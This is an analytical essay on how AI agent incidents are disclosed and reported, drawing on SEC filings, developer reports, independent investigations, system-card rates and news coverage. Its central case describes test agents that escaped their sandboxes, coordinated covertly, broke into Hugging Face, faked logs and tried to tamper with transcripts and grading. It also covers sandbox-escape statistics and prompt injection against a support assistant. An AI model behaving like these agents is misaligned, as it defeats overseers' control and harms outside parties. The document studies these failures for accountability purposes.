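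Manifold has a commercial interest in alarming figures about agents, because they help sell agent security. This is a reason to check its coding, which others can do because the incidents are public. Manifold also had to choose which incidents to include. Another vendor, Enkrypt AI, runs an *Agent Incident Registry* that separates cases where a real party suffered harm from those where a researcher showed that harm was possible. Including or excluding the researchers' demonstrations could change both the number of incidents and the share with full details, because researchers usually want to explain how their attacks worked.

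### Incidents in reports to investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must file annual reports (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) and notices of important events (Form 8-K) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked whether AI incidents that were already public appeared in these filings.

The researchers started with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and tried to match each to a listed American company. They excluded 400 because they could not identify the organisation with enough confidence, 398 because the record named only generic or individual actors, and 243 because the company was private. After removing a few foreign and delisted companies, they had 307 incidents at 21 companies. For each incident, they searched the company's filings over the following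 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence, without a clear account of the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

How much companies appear to disclose depends on whether the general warnings in the third row are counted. A general warning had to name at least the class of technology or the class of harm, so a sentence about "technology risks" did not qualify. Only 84 of the 278 warnings matched the incident on both technology and harm. The other 194 matched on one. For example, a company whose chatbot gave dangerous advice might warn investors about chatbots and copyright, which matches the technology but not the harm.

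A risk warning describes what might happen, so investors can learn from it that the company's lawyers have thought about AI, but not that anything has gone wrong. Microsoft told investors in 2018 that "AI algorithms may be flawed", which would have been true even in a year without failures. Chincholikar and Chawla did not test whether companies added their warnings after the incidents, so some of the language may have been in the filings for years.

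Most of the incidents that did appear in company disclosures involved a financial cost or a court case. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for winding down a business that bought and sold homes by algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment connected with Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI appeared, either directly or through a legal consequence.

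The count of seven is less certain than the overall result. A second coder disagreed with all three classifications in the legal-consequence row, and the total is between five and seven depending on how one resolves those cases. Chincholikar and Chawla also read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents they had classed as undisclosed and found no disclosures they had missed. Because the sample was small, the miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. Across 300 incidents, that would mean roughly 20 more disclosures, several times the number they found, but about nine in ten incidents would still be absent from the filings.

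The sample is a larger problem for readers interested in agents. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, and many of these involve driver assistance, content moderation or recommendation systems. The search also covered only three types of SEC form, so an incident that Microsoft described fully, but only on its own blog, would count as undisclosed.

### Why another study found half of the incidents covered

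*Whose Risks Count?* studies a similar question with a larger sample and seems to reach a conclusion much more favorable to companies. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They kept the 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had filed both before and after the event. Language models then sorted the incidents and the risk warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels closely matched a human coder's.

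An incident is "covered" if the company disclosed that type of risk both before the incident and in its next filing. It is "missed" if the company did neither. Reporting the incident in a Form 8-K also counts as disclosure afterwards.

| | Disclosed afterwards | Not disclosed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Type of risk disclosed beforehand | Covered: 845 (44.5%) | Dropped: 7 (0.4%) |
| Not disclosed beforehand | Eventually disclosed: 99 (5.2%) | Missed: 950 (50.0%) |

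*Whose Risks Count?* found that half of the incidents were missed, while Chincholikar and Chawla found that 97.7% were in neither of their top two rows. These results hardly conflict, because most incidents that *Whose Risks Count?* counts as covered would fall in Chincholikar and Chawla's row for general warnings.

A company's risk disclosures can cover a type of incident without revealing that one took place. In January 2026, Meta warned investors about prompt injection (hidden or deceptive instructions fed to a model) and other issues with AI agents. In April, hackers began getting its AI support assistant to reset passwords, and took over Instagram accounts. Meta later revised its risk language in general terms but did not acknowledge that the risk had materialised, so readers could not learn of the incident from those passages.

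The researchers got a similar result when they asked the narrower question. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. After 746 of the 845 covered incidents, the company left the relevant passage unchanged or revised it without adding anything about that type of risk.

The 50% figure also depends on how finely the researchers sort the risks. The missed share falls to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% if any warning about any harm from AI counts. The researchers defend the finer sorting because a broad category would treat a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers as disclosure of damage to the news media. Their reasoning seems right. They also had two models read 94 covered incidents next to the matching passages. Each model judged in 89 cases that the passage described the kind of harm that had occurred, though nearly half of those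 passages were about the company's AI in general.

The study's main result is that company filings disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures (breakdowns, errors and attacks) but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The researchers' explanation is that a failing product costs the company money, while damage to public debate usually doesn't. Most agent incidents would presumably count as system failures, so they would look comparatively well covered.

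The share of incidents that company disclosures missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but this does not necessarily mean that companies became more candid. Companies began adding AI warnings in large numbers after the release of ChatGPT, whether or not they had had an incident. Of the 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of AI risk, only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. As warnings spread, they cover more incidents even if companies report no more of them.

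### What developers publish about their agents

An incident report is easier to interpret if the developer has already published its safety test results. If an agent deletes a customer's files, for example, those results could show whether the developer had seen this in testing, and how often. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for such information on 30 widely used or otherwise prominent agents, as of 31 December 2025.

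The 2025 AI Agent Index covers 30 agents, selected from 95 candidates, that were general-purpose, publicly available and able to act with some independence. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents and gave developers four weeks to correct their entries. They did no testing of their own. Of the 240 safety fields (eight per agent), 135 were empty. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card.

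Most of the 30 agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish safety tests of the models. Those tests can't replace safety tests of the agents themselves. Staufer told Free Malaysia Today that critical behaviour also comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies. A model that behaves well in a chat window may behave quite differently once another company gives it access to a customer database.

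In the index, "none found" means that the researchers found no public information, while "none" means that they confirmed an absence. The distinction matters because an agent may have been tested even if the public can't see the results. HubSpot, for example, reports that an outside firm tested its Breeze agents' defences against intruders, but gives no methods or results. Other agents may not have been tested at all. Developers could have cleared this up, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

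The index doesn't count undisclosed incidents or cover products that companies use only internally. The agents that edited DseWiki were doing training tasks at OpenAI, so the public wouldn't have learned about them from the index even if every product in it had a perfect score.

### Whether the gaps are evidence of concealment

Chincholikar and Chawla found that 97.7% of incidents do not appear in company disclosures, but they do not conclude that companies are hiding them. They observed only that the incidents were left out, whereas concealing an incident from investors also requires a company to know about it and have some reason to think investors should hear of it.

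US securities law requires companies to disclose material information, meaning information a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A misleading AI-generated picture in Google's search results may matter a great deal to the person in it but be trivial relative to Alphabet's revenue. Every incident in the sample was also already public, so leaving it out of a quarterly report would hardly have kept it secret.

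A small calculation shows how little an absence from the filings proves. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is trying to hide an incident from investors. A company that is hiding it never mentions it, and a company that isn't still leaves it out 97% of the time because it is immaterial. After searching the filings and finding nothing, the reader should put the chance of concealment at

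0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.97) ≈ 0.205

or 20.5%. The search has told her almost nothing. It would tell her much more about an incident that cost $400 million, because an honest company would be very likely to report that.

OpenAI and Anthropic are private and file no such reports, so neither study of filings can show whether they conceal incidents. In *Whose Risks Count?*, 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the SEC, and OpenAI alone was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, by Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, proposes reversing the 2012 changes that let large private firms avoid public reporting.

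Immateriality can't explain the gaps in Manifold's ledger, because someone had already made those incidents public. The best defence of the gaps is security. Hal Lonas, the chief technology officer of Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days is a long time, but that the right delay depends on how long a company needs to fix the vulnerability. Jack Nelson, the security chief at Ivanti, would often warn a product's users before telling the public.

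This is a good argument for withholding a working attack, and perhaps a system prompt that shows how to manipulate an agent. It is a much weaker argument for withholding the model version once a fix is in place. Nelson himself suggests learning from the CVE system, the public catalogue of software flaws, whose entries routinely list the affected versions. If software companies can publish which versions have a flaw that attackers might exploit, AI developers can usually say which model misbehaved.

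Few companies publish full details of an incident, perhaps because nobody requires them to rather than because they want secrecy. In August 2026 a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a framework under which members would disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Until something like it exists, each company decides how much detail to give, and an omission may reflect a lawyer's caution, a missing log or a writer who didn't think the software version mattered.

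Showing that a company concealed an incident requires evidence of what it knew and when. OpenAI, for example, knew about the misused API key for months before it told the public, so slow detection can't explain that part of the delay. The dates don't show whether the company spent those months investigating, waiting to publish the case alongside others, or hoping to avoid disclosing it.

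## What company reports and outside investigations can establish

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is probably the best-documented agent incident so far. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators all published accounts, and each had records that the others lacked. For most incidents, the public gets one account at best. Here, readers can see what the first account got right and what changed when the others came out.

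### What the victim could see

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox without internet access. Some of them began exchanging messages through Artifactory, the repository from which they installed software, and later got onto the internet. They found credentials there belonging to Hugging Face users. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to reach its production servers, where they collected more credentials and copied private data and code. Most of this account comes from a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

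When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew only part of what had happened. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described what the company had found in its own logs, which held more than 17,000 recorded events. The company concluded, correctly, that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. It could also tell which datasets and credentials the intruder had reached.

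Hugging Face's logs couldn't show who was running the agents. The company wrongly assumed that an attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model (one whose safeguards somebody has bypassed) or an unrestricted open-weight one, and it reported the case to law enforcement. The agents were running on a developer's own models, with some safeguards switched off for a test. Hugging Face sensibly didn't suggest a motive or estimate the number of agents, since a server log records actions and one agent can produce thousands of them.

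### How the two companies found the link

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the breach on 17 July, as a customer asking whether the intruder had accessed any of its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server had appeared in its investigation.

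Hugging Face disclosed the breach five days before OpenAI announced its models' role in it on 21 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The match between the two companies' accounts is about as good as evidence gets for establishing who did it, because each company held half of the evidence and neither had an obvious reason to invent its half.

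The first statement was less reliable about which models were involved. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes OpenAI naming GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable "pre-release" model. By August OpenAI was describing the second model as a research prototype it had never intended to release. The two descriptions would give customers quite different ideas of what OpenAI was about to sell.

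Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI also said later that Astra, its next flagship, was not involved. That is only just compatible with another passage in OpenAI's technical report. On 19 July, a different unreleased model from the same family as Astra regained administrator access to Artifactory, using material that the earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI treats this as activity against its own infrastructure rather than part of the Hugging Face breach, so whether a model related to Astra took part in "the incident" depends on what OpenAI counts as part of it.

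### When OpenAI noticed

The date of detection has the same problem. OpenAI gives 19 July, but its own chronology contains at least three earlier candidates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in Artifactory and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were passing messages through Artifactory. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
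- On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed under the agents' activity, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and made repairs, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

OpenAI took eight days after the break-in on 11 July to notice anything, although people at the company had seen the underlying behaviour more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and writes that leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed signals. That seems a fair reading of OpenAI's account, and more useful to most readers than the technical detail of the intrusion.

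### Where the accounts agree and differ

On the same day as OpenAI's report, two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research published their own findings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on the agents' messages and written reasoning, which Hugging Face never had. By then newspapers had been explaining the agents' motive for a month. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote on 29 July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test.

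| | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 26 August | METR and Redwood, 26 August | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Not given | Agents running on two models | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 in the attack | Tens of thousands of actions (Axios, July) |
| Duration | "Over a weekend" | Internet access from 8 July, intrusion from 11 to 13 July | Message board from 8 July, attack from 11 to 13 July | A weekend (Axios, July) |
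| Detection | By its own monitoring, earlier that week | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Outside the investigation's scope | Warning signs weeks earlier (Axios, August) |
| Motive | Not given | Finding solutions to the test | Mainly understanding how the test was scored | Looking for answers (Fortune) |

The accounts differ least on duration. "Over a weekend" is nearly right, since 11 July was a Saturday. According to Dubach, Hugging Face later recovered traces from 9 July, when the agents were working from a computer outside both companies, and counted 17,613 actions in all. The incident lasted three days if it began when the agents entered Hugging Face, five if it began with the first recovered trace, and more than two months if it began on 8 May, when an agent first tried to use Artifactory to get onto the internet.

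The number of agents is the easiest figure to get wrong because there are three different counts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The victim also loosely describes its logs as holding tens of thousands of actions, which a careless reader could mistake for a count of agents.

### What the agents were after

In ExploitGym, an agent proves that it has broken into a target by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data hidden there. OpenAI describes the agents' attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal solutions, writing that they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR traced what the agents wrote to one another and reached a different conclusion.

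Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. No solutions to them existed for agents to steal, and many agents had already concluded this.

The agents also had no need to steal flags, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce one for any task. They held back because they had concluded from the paper that describes ExploitGym, in a sentence or two of reasoning, that the scorer would check the transcript of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to get around this check. Some tried to swap the target for an easier one, and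 others tried to tamper with their transcripts or with the grading itself. They turned to Hugging Face hoping that records of other ExploitGym runs would reveal how the scorer worked.

As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. About 700 agents had joined in breaking into another company, largely to learn how to get around the check.

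The difference affects how to prevent a repeat. Removing the impossible tasks might have helped here, as might watching more closely for agents' attempts to deceive a grader. Keeping answers off the internet can help when agents want answers, but it would not have helped in this case. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied were clearly interested in tampering with transcripts, and it thinks this is an underestimate.

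The newspaper version is not false, because the agents were cheating and some of them looked for test material.

OpenAI reports that the agents asked one another for public material about its evaluations and downloaded private files belonging to CyberGym, another security test. METR wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer, so some agents may have had other aims. The published accounts have also become closer to METR's view. Dubach notes that a later edit to one replaced strong language about answer keys with a more cautious statement.

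### What the investigators could and could not check

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI granted access, chose the dates in scope (26 June to 13 July), agreed on the seven questions and could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. The investigators write that, except where they note it, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

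The outside investigators received a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had made inaccessible.

On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Selecting transcripts this way can make an attack look like the agents' main activity. When the investigators pointed out the gap, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen simply because the agent had accessed the message board, and they revised their report substantially. They then tested how complete their dataset was, which few incident reports do, by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for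 the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the dataset covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

Agents could have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The investigators think this is unlikely. They also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had faked the recorded result of a command. All the cases they noticed were small tests.

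OpenAI's report appears to conflict with this last finding. It states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate these records affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Perhaps OpenAI meant a different set of logs. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so neither document resolves the conflict. METR's account is more specific, with a count and a worked example.

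Another weakness is that the investigators relied on a model that had powered about 5% of the attackers. Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they had agents running on that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read them. It tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators did not catch it lying, but are not confident that they would have. Hugging Face avoided using a model involved in its breach, but only by accident. Commercial models refused to process its attack logs, so it used GLM-5.2, an uninvolved open-weight model.

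Several large questions were out of scope, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and how well OpenAI had responded. According to The Decoder, METR believes a full investigation should cover root causes and might take weeks or months. On those questions, the public mostly relies on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI reports that cheating increased during the training runs behind the main model, and that its production setup can make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI had engaged it.

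The limit on scope left a gap in the report. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had been improvising message boards since at least May, but the public didn't learn of DseWiki until nine days after the report came out.

METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with developers, and that while editing it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. It stands by its conclusions. Still, an investigator who relies on being invited back is less independent than an air accident inspector, who has a legal right to examine the wreckage.

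### How to read a rate in a system card

Incident reports describe what went wrong and seldom mention how many runs went right, but system cards often give rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports attempted sandbox escapes in 1.5% of runs.

The denominator is the number of test runs, not the number of times customers used the model, and the numerator includes failed attempts. The test was also adversarial, meaning that its designers set out to provoke the behaviour. An agent with an easy task and working tools has no reason to leave its sandbox, so a tester could watch thousands of ordinary runs and learn almost nothing. Impossible tasks are an obvious thing to test after ExploitGym, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had broadened its alignment testing to include them, along with longer tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents.

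To get from such a test to ordinary use, one would need to know how often the tempting situation comes up:

escape attempts per ordinary run = share of runs with the tempting situation × rate in that situation + attempts in all other situations

If one ordinary run in 10,000 resembles the test, the first term is 0.0001 × 1.5%, or 1.5 attempts per million runs. If one in ten does, it is 1,500 per million. Nobody outside the company knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the test provides no information about the second term.

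Another Anthropic test shows how much results depend on a test's design. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something useful just outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, puts the range at 21 to 32% and adds that the newer models misused what they found in only 0.6 to 1.6% of cases. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%. A headline writer could therefore report that Claude models leave their sandboxes a third of the time or hardly ever, depending on the test and the instructions.

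The unit matters as well. For the earlier Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use caught attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That looks at least 150 times better than 1.5%. But a completion is a single response from the model, and an agent's run can contain many. If a run had 150 completions, each with an independent 0.01% chance of such an attempt, the chance of at least one in the run would be

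1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 1.5%

Nobody can compare the two figures without knowing how long the runs were. The figures also concern different models and different behaviour, so we can't conclude that they agree.

A company can also miss incidents in its own tests even when it states how many runs it reviewed. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs for real break-ins after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The company noticed them only in August, while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

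Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Four incidents in 481 million is a rate of about one in 120 million, thousands of times lower than one in 23,500, although the agents' behaviour was the same. The larger pool includes many kinds of transcript in which a break-in may never have been possible, so a wide search helps to find cases but is a poor basis for calculating a rate.

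### A rate from a third party

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic, which planned to assess the transcripts itself, said the model was Claude Mythos 5.

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would not give the share of runs, because some runs contained more than one action. With so few runs, the percentage is imprecise. If the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval would be roughly 4 to 15%. The interval would be wider if agents in different runs could influence one another, as they did at OpenAI.

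AISI's 8.2% has an advantage over Anthropic's 1.5% because the institute ran the test, held the records and had no product to sell. But a cybersecurity test differs from ordinary use. It asks a model to attack something, and developers and testers commonly switch off the safeguards that customers' versions have. The 8.2% is a rate for that test, and the two figures don't show that Mythos 5 is five times as likely as Opus 5.5 to misbehave.

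### GTG-1002 and the limits of trust

In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on GTG-1002, its name for a hacking group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. By Anthropic's account, the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, broke into a few of them, and left 80 to 90% of the work to the agent. This was misuse rather than an agent incident, since the operators intended the attacks. The report is still a useful example of a primary source that outsiders could not verify.

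Anthropic could read the group's sessions with Claude, so it was well placed to know what had happened. But it published no logs and named no targets. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that the report also lacked indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file signatures, which let other defenders recognise an attack. Without these details, nobody else could look for the campaign in their own systems, test the attribution to China or check the 80 to 90% figure.

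Anthropic wrote in its report that it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some outsiders presumably saw more than the public did. The company first reported that the agent made thousands of requests per second, and soon after publication corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Outsiders could find the original figure implausible, but they had no data to work out the right one.

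The complaint is fair, though it does not show that the campaign was invented. Anthropic volunteered that Claude had often exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work. A company that only wanted to advertise how frighteningly capable its product was would probably have left that out.

### What makes a primary source strong

These cases suggest an order of importance for judging an account of an agent incident.

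1. Direct access to the agent's records. Hugging Face had excellent logs of its own systems and still misjudged who was behind the attack. Nobody can say much about an agent's reasons without its transcripts.
2. Published logs. They let strangers find mistakes that the account's authors missed. Even the Hugging Face breach does badly here, since OpenAI allowed the investigators to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning.
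3. Independence. It matters who paid, but also who chose the dates and questions and who could cut the text. AISI ran its own test, while METR needed OpenAI's permission for nearly everything.
4. Confirmation by an affected party. Matching credentials at two companies settled whose agents had broken in. A victim can rarely confirm why they did it.
5. A stated denominator. It comes last only because a single incident can be real without one. For any claim about how often agents misbehave, it comes first.

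## How news coverage selects and exaggerates incidents

Most people read news stories about incident reports and system cards rather than the documents themselves, and for some incidents a news story is the only account. News coverage often forces a company to respond when it would rather keep quiet. OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had edited DseWiki until Reuters had published the story. Google confirmed a press report that its Gemini models had hacked three companies earlier in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*.

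Reporters can also ask several people the same question and add facts that a company has no reason to mention. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) discussed OpenAI's safety disclosures alongside its contract with the US Defense Department, worth up to $200 million. It also noted that in January 2025 the government cut the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cybersecurity threats. An OpenAI incident report would be unlikely to include this, but it matters to readers who want to know who else might investigate.

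Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) point out in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* that journalists can uncover harms whose discovery conflicts with a company's goals. They cite the Dutch child benefits scandal and COMPAS, an American system for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. In both cases, reporters did much of the work of showing how an algorithm had treated people.

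### Which incidents become news

Editors choose AI stories much as they choose which protests to cover. They prefer new, dramatic events with a victim readers can picture and a company they have heard of. Some evidence suggests this is true of AI coverage, but it is weaker than the evidence from research on protests.

*Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a student coursework paper, offers the best clue about whether journalists favor new technologies. The students sorted the news reports in the AI Incident Database by topic. Robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent subjects from 2015 to 2018. Stories about robots then declined sharply, and reports about generative AI surged after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The students suggest that journalists had moved on from robots, although they could not check whether robots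 were also malfunctioning less. They attribute a dip in 2022 to the way the database collected its reports, so gaps in the database do not always reflect journalists' choices.

Incident records name the major AI companies most often, which TIME finds unsurprising given their market share. More users mean more chances for something to go wrong, so fame may not be the main reason these companies appear so often. But editors' preference for well-known names would produce the same pattern, and it is hard to separate the two effects without usage figures.

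Language seems to affect how quickly incidents are recorded, even when the victim is famous. In its roundup for February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) listed an apparently AI-generated or manipulated video from 2023 that used the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić, along with several Croatian cases from 2024. Modrić is one of the best-known athletes in the world, yet the listing came at least two years after the video. A fake video of a famous American athlete would probably have been listed sooner.

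Dull technical failures are also less likely to make the news. TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, told IT Brew that the biggest incidents come from agents with too much access and employees who trust what those agents do, rather than from rogue AI. He has a commercial interest in saying so, because his company sells protection against such incidents, but they do lack the villain that a rogue AI gives a news story.

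A fault is more likely to make the news when it occurs during a dramatic incident, as happened at OpenAI on 20 September 2026. An agent in a training run bypassed the network filters and contacted a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. Tom's Hardware put the failed "kill switch" and the "rogue agent" in its headline, which is fair, since a failed shutdown is a serious fault. If an engineer had found the same fault when no agent was misbehaving, it would probably have been added to a repair list and never reported in the news.

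### AI risks in the news of different countries

Allaham and colleagues studied which AI risks journalists write about. They collected English-language online articles published from January 2022 to October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used GPT-4o to find articles that described negative effects of AI, summarise each effect and sort it into one of seven risk categories. This produced 36,793 negative effects from 12,385 articles. On a test sample of 300 effects, the model's sorting agreed well with the researchers' own, with an F1 score of 0.90 out of 1 (the score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms).

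The table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned four of the categories. An article could mention several.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
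| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

News coverage of AI differed moderately between countries. South African news reported more on jobs and inequality, while Australian news reported more on fraud and cyberattacks. Risks from the way people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much, were the least covered category, mentioned in only 9.3% of all articles.

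The American articles showed a sharper divide by politics. The researchers took each outlet's political leaning from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Malicious use came up in 43.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36.2% of those from left-wing ones, and discrimination in 36.1% and 24.9%. The two sides meant different things by discrimination. Right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

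Outlets also described AI failures differently. Left-wing outlets tended to write about systems that were unreliable or had weak safeguards, while right-wing outlets tended to write about systems that might escape human control or wipe out humanity. The right-wing figures are less certain than the others because they come from only about 460 articles.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), an earlier study by the same three researchers, used a similar method on 16,312 articles from 27 countries. About half (50.6%) mentioned risks to society, mostly economic harm and deception, and 32.9% mentioned legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations. Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance and damage to mental health, came up in 14.2%, unsafe content in 8.3%, existential risks in 7.2% and environmental risks in 1.9%. Outlets at either political extreme reported more on AI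 risks than those in the centre. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-wing ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental risks less often (0.7% against 2.4%).

GPT-4o did much worse at this sorting, with an average F1 score of 0.60, so the researchers reported only the six categories in which it had found at least 70% of the relevant cases. One category they dropped covers system and operational risks, including poor performance and disrupted services. An incident in which an agent deletes a customer's database would most naturally belong there. The study therefore provides little evidence of how much attention agent incidents get.

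The two studies overlap too much for one to confirm the other. They draw on the same news archive, period and language, and both mostly miss outlets behind paywalls. Only 17.5% of the articles selected for the six-country study could be downloaded. Both studies also cover news only up to October 2024, before most of the agent incidents in the public record.

The two studies' results make it risky to judge how common a harm is by how much news coverage it gets. AI systems sold around the world presumably fail in much the same ways in Johannesburg and Tel Aviv, yet readers in the two places hear about quite different dangers. Neither study shows that the news gets the proportions wrong, because the articles include warnings about the future as well as reports of past events, and nobody knows what the correct share for a harm such as privacy would be.

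### What the OECD's monitor follows

The OECD runs a monitor that automatically detects AI incidents and hazards in news stories. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), a working paper based on it, sorts the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. The OECD found that some themes take up a growing share of coverage, others take up a shrinking share, and others get attention in bursts.

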